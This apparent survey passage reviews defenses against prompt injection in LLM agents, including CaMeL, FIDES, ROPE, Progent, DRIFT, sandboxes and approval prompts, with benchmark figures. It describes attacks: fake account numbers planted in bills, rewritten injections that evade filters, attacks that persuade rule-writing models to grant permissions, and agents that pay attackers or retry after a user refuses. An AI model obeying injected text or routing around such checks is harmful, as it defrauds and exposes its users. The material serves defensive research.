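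CaMeL's interpreter can also give a value the wrong label. Suppose a program sets the payee to supplier A, then changes it to supplier B if the bill mentions B. If the bill does not mention B, the second instruction never runs, and the payee keeps its trusted label even though the bill's contents determined who got the money. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that its system inherits this flaw, and leaves the repair to future work.

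*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three other gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's initial prompt, which may contain text the user copied from somewhere else. An attacker can manipulate the output the user reads. A program's running time can also reveal something about private data.

*CaMeLoT* adds that CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express requirements about a whole task, such as requiring a step to happen eventually. For example, a policy can block a payment, but it cannot easily ensure that the agent files a receipt afterwards.

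Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who receive too many approval requests will stop reading them. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

### Combining labels in FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system, makes the rules for labels more explicit. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern. But FIDES's main model, called the planner, chooses one step at a time instead of writing a complete program in advance, and it can take some results into account.

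Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent derives something new from several pieces of data, the system combines their labels with an operation written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

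{Ann, Ben, Cara} ⊔ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}

A result is trusted only if all its sources are trusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, which gave each output file the highest secrecy classification of any data the program had read.

It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's context influenced its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. Under this rule, an ordinary agent that opened one stranger's file would make all its later tool calls untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern. It hides a result only if the result would change the label of the planner's context, so the planner can still read trusted data directly.

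Before a tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic checks. If ℓ₀ is the integrity label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments, the first check requires that:

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

The second check applies to tools that send data out. It requires that everyone who will receive the data be allowed to read it.

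The first check prevents untrusted text from influencing a consequential action. The second limits the damage from an injection without preventing it, because even a deceived agent cannot send data to people who are not permitted to read it. A developer can relax the first check for some arguments. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message, so that an agent can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

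In the bill example, the planner's decision to pay is trusted because it follows from the user's request. The account number comes from the file, so it is labeled U, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the payment. As with CaMeL, this happens whether the number is real or fake.

FIDES lets untrusted text influence a decision to a limited degree. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any new email requests a meeting. The planner's next step depends on whether there is such a request, but reading the emails would expose it to injections. It therefore sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, and the answer can only be one of those two words. An attacker who sends an email can make the answer false but cannot put an instruction in it. The answer's label records how much information it can carry, and a policy may accept a yes or no where it would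 reject free text.

This exception needs some care because many small answers can together give an attacker considerable control. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and a planner could react differently to each combination.

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can prevent private data from flowing directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. The proof does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the agent creates a calendar event only when a private email requests a meeting, anyone who sees the event can infer that the email requested one. Preventing this would require blocking many ordinary actions after the agent had read anything private.

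In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the policies were off and none when they were on. But Costa and colleagues had labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This guaranteed that the labels were correct for these attacks, whereas a company would have to choose its labels without knowing where the next attack would come from.

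### Checking origins in ROPE

Whether a source is suitable depends on the request. If a user writes, "Send the report to the address in Alice's email," the agent should take the address from that email, but it should not do so if the user typed the address. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that chooses its rules separately for each request.

ROPE trusts the user's request, the user's account details, and fields in the user's own records that outsiders cannot edit. It also trusts content from a source the user named, if the platform has verified the source's identity. It treats everything else as untrusted, including the body of any unsigned file or web page, even one the user asked the agent to read.

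Before anyone uses the agent, the developers list the arguments that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each one a default rule. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads only trusted information and adjusts the rules to the task. These are the main ones:

| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Values in the user's request or account details |
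| Sourced | The same, plus values from verified sources that the user named |
| Record | Values in the request, the account details or the user's protected records |
| Constant | One value that the router chose from the request |
| Explicit | None, unless the router replaces this rule for the task |
| Free | Any value |

As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of each text it reads. Before a tool changes anything or sends data out, the software checks the arguments. If *x*ₚ is the value of argument *p*, and *A*ₚ is the set of values that the rule for *p* accepts, the call goes ahead only if:

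*x*ₚ ∈ *A*ₚ for every argument *p* on the list

Under the Prompt, Sourced and Record rules, a value must appear in full in an accepted text. The software does not match parts of longer names, so a trusted email that mentions notevil.com does not authorize the agent to contact evil.com.

Ma and colleagues prove two results about these three rules. The first is that a value never passes the check if it appears only in text a stranger could have written. The second is that rewording that text cannot change the decision about a given value. An attacker who keeps rephrasing an injection may therefore change what the agent attempts, but not what the check allows.

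The proofs assume that the platform identifies sources correctly, that the list of harmful arguments is complete, and that the protected records contain only trusted values. The agent itself could violate the last assumption. If it saved a stranger's account number in the user's list of payees, a later check would find the number in a trusted record. ROPE must therefore check each value the agent writes to a record at least as strictly as any later use of that record requires.

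The check does not establish that a value is right for the task, so an injection may still lead the agent to choose the wrong recipient from several accepted ones. The check also offers no protection where the Free rule applies, and that rule usually has to apply to the text of a message. In one test, an injected instruction made the agent send a phishing link to a colleague whom the user had named.

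The router never reads the attacker's text, but it can choose a rule that is too lax. Across 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with Opus and 5.8% with Gemini. When software canceled every change that loosened a default, no attack succeeded with any of the four routers tested.

Ma and colleagues also describe a task much like the bill example. A user asked the agent to get an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. There was no attack, but the account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment as it would have blocked one to a thief.

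ROPE could have allowed the payment if the number had arrived in a verified email from a company the user had named. This would stop a stranger pretending to be the company, but not a criminal who had taken over its email account.

### Permission rules in Progent

Progent does not track where values came from. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, control an agent with a list of rules about its tools and their arguments. In their main example, the agent may send messages on the chat service Slack only to the user, whose name there is "alice". In simplified notation, the rule is:

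```text
allow send_slack_msg
  when { to == "alice" }
  fallback return "This call is not allowed"
```

A Progent rule can require an exact value, set a numerical limit or match a pattern. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, the agent receives a fallback message and can continue with the rest of the task.

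Writing rules by hand for every request would be tedious, so a language model writes the first set from the user's request and can propose changes after the agent has read something. In the example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The agent has to read the email to learn that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, which requires permission to use more tools. A later email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission.

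Progent deals with both proposals in the same way. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *A*(*P*′) the set that the proposed rules *P*′ would allow. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically adopts new rules that allow nothing the old rules did not. Any other change needs approval. An injection may deceive the model that writes the rules, but it cannot give the agent a new permission without approval. About 6% of proposed changes in AgentDojo needed approval.

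Approval can come from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects every request. To represent a careless user, Shi and colleagues accepted every request in their main tests, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Automatic approval removes the guarantee, so that result depended partly on the model's ability to write good rules.

The guarantee has a weakness even when nobody approves anything carelessly. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the initial rules allow payments to any account. After reading the file, the model may propose allowing payments only to the account on the bill. Because this change reduces the number of permitted calls, Progent adopts it automatically, even if an attacker put their own account number on the bill.

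A company could prevent this with a fixed rule that allows payments only to saved payees. Progent supports such rules and gives them priority over rules the model writes. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that use only the permissions the task requires, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

### Taking powers away

Some restrictions apply to the whole agent and don't require judging individual values. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. For example, an attacker can do little with an agent that can only look up the status of an order.

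Under Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of the following within one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision. That November, Willison discussed the rule in a post that also covered *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose results support it. Earlier that year, he had called the similar combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

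A payment agent has to read strangers' bills, access a bank account and send money, so under the Rule of Two somebody should supervise its payments. Supervision protects the user only if the supervisor checks the account number, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

An agent with only two of the three can still do harm. For example, one that reads web pages and edits a public website has no secrets to leak, but an attacker could make it publish false information.

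An agent can also give up a power partway through a task. Dongol studied this by comparing a real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injections let an attacker learn only what the attacker could also learn from the imaginary agent. Under this definition, an assistant may send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, if the user has authorized that, but an injection must not make it also send a password reset code.

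Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one tool call, and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the software's responses.

Revoking the tools later is not enough. If an agent reads a stranger's email and then a private file before losing its ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the file first.

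In another of Dongol's examples, the software treats a user's approval of a reply as permission to send the next message, whatever it contains. An injection can then make the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval and blocks the real reply. Tying the approval to the exact recipient and text prevents this, although an attacker who can measure the timing of messages may still learn a little.

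Dongol's standard covers only leaks, so the results do not apply to a fraudulent payment that reveals no private data. Because an agent that can do nothing also meets the standard, Dongol says developers must test separately whether the agent can finish its tasks.

### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox is useful for agents that write and run code, because nobody can list every command they might need. The operating system or a virtual machine runs the code in an isolated environment, with access only to the files and network addresses the developer has chosen. In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, a sandbox would have limited what the attacker's program could read, change or send, though it might not have stopped the program from running.

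How much a sandbox helps depends on what it contains and what can leave it. If it contains the user's passwords and has an open internet connection, the attacker's program can steal them. Files that leave the sandbox are also a risk. Dongol distinguishes injected programs whose changes the system discards from those whose changes persist. A persistent change can alter data that the agent later sends as part of its normal plan, so the attacker does not need to make the agent call an extra tool.

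A sandbox does nothing about a false account number, because the payment tool has to reach the bank outside.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to steal data. In the 2023 post on the Dual LLM pattern, Willison advised developers not to let an agent with access to sensitive data send web requests to arbitrary addresses. Links and images need limits too, because their addresses can carry private data. Willison recommended a list of approved addresses, on sites that would not pass the data on.

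EchoLeak got around Copilot's list of approved sites because a Microsoft Teams address on the list failed that last condition. The restriction depended on the list being correct, not on recognizing the malicious email.

### From research to products

Copilot already limited links and images when Aim Labs attacked it. The finer controls are less mature, and the test results for CaMeL, FIDES, ROPE and Progent come from benchmarks, not from products in daily use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* called CaMeL an academic prototype in 2025 and proposed changes to prepare it for use in companies. Much of the 2026 research extends CaMeL to new settings, such as desktop software and groups of agents.

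Progent is probably the easiest of the four to add to an existing agent, because it sits between the agent and its tools and requires no change to the agent's internal design. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES.

ROPE and similar designs also need cooperation from the services an agent uses. Ma and colleagues say that coverage is uneven, though many platforms already track who sent a message or who owns a record. The software that runs the agent must also preserve this information until the agent acts. If an email service verifies a supplier's address but the agent's software keeps only the text of the message, a later check cannot determine whether the account number came from the supplier or a stranger.

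## What restriction costs and where it still fails

A rule that stops an agent from paying a thief can also stop it from paying an honest supplier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both security and clean utility, meaning how well the agent does its tasks when there is no attack, for ten defenses. Four of these restrict the agent's actions: CaMeL, ROPE, Progent and DRIFT. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and uses other models to check departures from the plan.

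### Ten defenses and six rounds of attack

AutoDojo's attacker does not know which defense the agent uses and learns only how often each injected text succeeds. In each round, a language model reviews the results so far, generates a hypothesis about why some texts worked and others failed, and writes a new text. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the best new text. The same text has to work for many user requests, because someone who edits a bill or a web page cannot know why an agent will read it.

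The main tests used five target models, most of them small or older, and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The static attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The reminder is a sentence before each tool result that tells the agent not to follow instructions in that result.

| Defense | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean utility |
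|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

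The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues required it to use new text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

On the banking tasks, which matter most for a payment agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 56.3%, not far below the 67.4% with no defense. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file. The static attack openly addressed the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adaptive version was written as part of the bill and listed a small fee, an account number and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard removed none of it, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

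CaMeL and ROPE stopped every banking attack on GPT-4o-mini. Four of ROPE's five developers also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

These success rates are a poor guide to how often attacks would work on a frontier agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time even without a defense, so the defenses had almost nothing to stop. But the attack also had only six rounds. With hundreds of attempts, the search by Nasr and colleagues usually beat PIGuard, even on a stronger model. To save money, Ma and colleagues also developed their attacks on Progent and DRIFT against versions that used a cheaper model to write or check the rules. An attacker who practiced on the real configuration might do better.

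### Tasks that leave the decision to a document

Attack success depended heavily on how much the user left open. AutoDojo divides tasks into three kinds. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as changing their address to one stated in the request. In a task with open parameters, the user names the action but the agent has to find some of the details, as when the user asks it to pay a bill in a file. In a task with an open action, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in some text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

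The table shows how often the adaptive attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

If the user has asked an agent only to change an address, an attacker has to inject something like a command to make the agent send a payment, and a filter might notice it. But when the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the user has already told it to carry out the entries, so the attacker only has to add one that looks like the others. A filter that removed such entries would also remove the user's real ones.

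Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% on every kind of task with the three models in the main results. When a request names no action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read information, so they block an injected payment however the attacker words it, but they would also block a genuine payment on the to-do list.

Only four tasks, with 24 attack cases, had an open action. With another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, five of the 24 attacks (20.8%) got past Progent. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second benchmark with 12 open-action tasks, presented in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 5.5% of the time on fully specified tasks and 26.3% when the action was open. The pattern did not appear in one of that benchmark's three groups of tasks.

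### The cost in unfinished tasks

PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points on the three models in the main results, and by 10.6 points on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. DRIFT's effect varied more, lowering the rate from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 but slightly raising it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL, the most secure of the ten defenses, lowered the rate the most on four of the five models.

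CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller loss. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites their figures for OpenAI's o3, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. That model is stronger than most of those in AutoDojo, and CaMeL depends on a model writing a correct program before it has seen any of the data, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

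Better models will not help as much if the task is impossible to plan in advance. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the shopper to log in. Ma and colleagues measured clean utility on this benchmark too:

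| Defense | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Progent seemed to reduce agents' usefulness only slightly on AgentDojo, but it made them nearly useless here. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tools, which makes it harder to write suitable rules. In their tests, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. ROPE did best, probably because it lets the agent change its plan freely and checks only the values that could cause harm.

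Restrictions also use computing power. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, an agent with Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the rules and reconsidered them after each tool call.

### Rules that a model writes

Some of these defenses rely on a language model to write or adjust the rules, and an attacker can try to deceive that model.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense with three parts. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planner lists the expected tool calls and the requirements for their arguments. If the agent later departs from the plan, a validator allows the new call if it only reads information. If the call would change something or contact an outside party, a model judges whether it fits the user's intent. A third component looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request and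 deletes them.

DRIFT's planner works without recognizing an attack. Its validator can misjudge a harmful step that looks like part of the task, and its third component is a filter. Ma and colleagues suspect that these learned parts explain why their adaptive attack succeeded more than twice as often as the static attack against DRIFT on all three main models, although its success rate never exceeded 9%.

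Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack meant to get Progent's rule-writing model to add a permission for a harmful action. The attack described the action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized. They configured Progent to allow such rule updates, and used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writing model.

The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense and 4.2% with Progent. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They tested one handwritten text on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites. They work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

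Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, had already tried three adaptive attacks of their own, including an automated search, while approving every new permission. They report that these attacks raised the success rate only slightly. The two studies are encouraging, but neither used an attack as strong as the searches that broke the classifiers.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) used an evolving attack that took the defense into account. No attack succeeded when the researchers supplied the ideal policy for each task. When a model wrote the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in no others.

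### Rules that allow too much

Software enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which describes a restricted coding agent, notes that enforcement cannot correct a permission the policy granted on purpose.

Small differences in how a rule checks a tool call's arguments can greatly affect how many harmful calls it blocks. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four versions of a program that approves or blocks tool calls, and tested each against 33 variations of harmful calls. Some variations added a second recipient to an email, and others used a web address that resembled an approved one. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. The version that granted only what the user's task required let 1 through.

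Labels can also be too permissive. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

Untrusted text can also end up labeled as trusted when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested a group of agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. In one task, an agent read two people's websites so that another agent could send them feedback. One site contained an injection, and the first agent's text carried it into the second agent's instructions, which CaMeL trusted. Every successful attack on this setup worked this way. No attack succeeded when instructions and data stayed separate as they passed between agents.

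*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to command-line agents and found no clear benefit from either. In nine of ten comparisons, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no defense. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Command lines are hard to restrict because a single tool can read, delete and send files, so permission to use it covers almost everything an attacker might want.

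All of these are engineering mistakes or poor choices of scope. Developers can correct them without having to recognize an attack.

### False values and misleading text

A call can satisfy every rule and still contain a false value, even if the quarantined model is allowed to return only an email address. In one test from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the attacker supplied an address at a misspelled version of a company's domain so that the agent would send a report to the attacker.

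*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four systems that track information flow left the same kinds of cases unsolved, including the document-directed payment that got past CaMeL. It calls these cases the "semantic limit" of such defenses, because labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true.

A list of saved payees helps only with suppliers already on it. With a new supplier, a person or a system has to judge whether the account number is plausible, so the defense again depends on recognizing the fraud.

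Text that leads to no harmful tool call is even harder to restrict. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's accounts, and an injection makes the agent leave out a large debt. The agent has only read a file and answered its user, as it should, but the user may now make a bad decision. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly chose not to address such harm, and Shi and colleagues also exclude it from Progent's scope. Software could warn the user that a summary used untrusted sources, but almost every summary of outside text would carry that warning.

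DRIFT does try to address misleading text. Its developers give the example of an instruction to recommend a certain hotel in the final answer, which changes none of the agent's tool calls. DRIFT's filter is supposed to find and delete this instruction, which again requires recognizing an attack. The filter would have little chance against a false hotel review that contained no instruction. Shi and colleagues left two attacks on hotel choice out of their tests because someone who controls the hotel's information can change it, and even a person could not detect the change.

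### Leaks through the agent's behavior

An agent's actions can reveal private data even when no message contains it, which security researchers call a side channel. For example, a calendar event can reveal that someone requested a meeting in a private email.

Narisetty and colleagues recount that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. In one, an attacker caused an error, and whether the program stopped there revealed private information. Closing such channels would block many ordinary actions, though it does not require recognizing an attack.

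### Users who approve everything

When a rule is too strict for a legitimate task, most of these systems can ask the user to make an exception. The attack success rate against Progent on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer was security-conscious and would refuse to add a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients. The reviewer therefore had to recognize the attack, which is difficult if the approval request shows only an unfamiliar account number.

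Many users do not review requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show the code inside. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines rather than trust. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another way.

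Asking users for approval less often may help if the system still asks about the important actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve each time the system asked. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when it asked about everything, 62% when it never asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under that last policy came from actions the system no longer asked about. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so these results only weakly support any particular one.

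A sandbox can also reduce the number of permission prompts, since actions inside it need less review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in Claude Code.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who controlled the model completely and kept asking for approval. With no other restriction, the attacker always got a severe action approved eventually, because even a careful reviewer sometimes makes a mistake. When software refused every request after the first in a task, the attacker's success rate fell to 17.3%. These rates depend on assumptions about how often reviewers make mistakes.

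### Whether to combine both kinds of defense

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues for using detection to make deception less likely to succeed and isolation to limit the damage when it does. In its tests, Claude refused all 26 blatant injections and GPT-5.6 refused all 30, but earlier GPT and Gemini models obeyed 18 and 27 of 36, respectively. A company without restrictions in place could therefore lose much of its protection just by switching models.

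Combining defenses has worked well in static tests. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and 0.3% of the time when it was combined with Progent. But the search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat Meta SecAlign, so against such an attacker, most of the protection would have to come from Progent.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If *A* and *B* are the events that an attack gets past each of two layers, then:

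*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*)

Suppose a filter and a payment rule each stop 90% of attacks when tested alone. If their failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. But the attacks that pass the filter may be mostly ordinary-looking bills with false account numbers, and a rule that limits only the amount would allow many of those too. The share of attacks that get past both could then be close to 10%.

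Filters can also cover a gap that restrictions leave. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests on two small Qwen models, the strictest restrictions let through 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks. Every successful attack made the agent put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. Adding spotlighting and a detector reduced both rates to zero. The larger model still completed all its ordinary tasks, but the smaller one's completion rate fell from 71% to 44%. The attacks were static, so a less obvious false statement might have passed.

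The main objection to layering is that a weak layer may make people careless about the others. *AutoPI* (2026) quotes a developer's warning that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. A company that saw PIGuard stop every static attack might give its payment agent more freedom, even though an attacker could get past the filter with six rounds of rewriting. This is a reason not to relax the restrictions, but it doesn't show that the filter itself does harm. A developer could choose the restrictions as if there were no filter, then add one if the agent still finishes nearly as many tasks.

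Another of Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations shows that relaxing one layer of defense can be risky even when another seems to make it largely redundant. Their software tracked whether an agent had read untrusted text and, if so, asked a person to approve more of its actions. While the tracking worked, relaxing the general requirement to approve dangerous actions saved work, and the share of attacks that caused severe harm stayed at about 1.5%. When the tracking failed, the share was 7.7% under the relaxed requirement and 1.7% under the original one.
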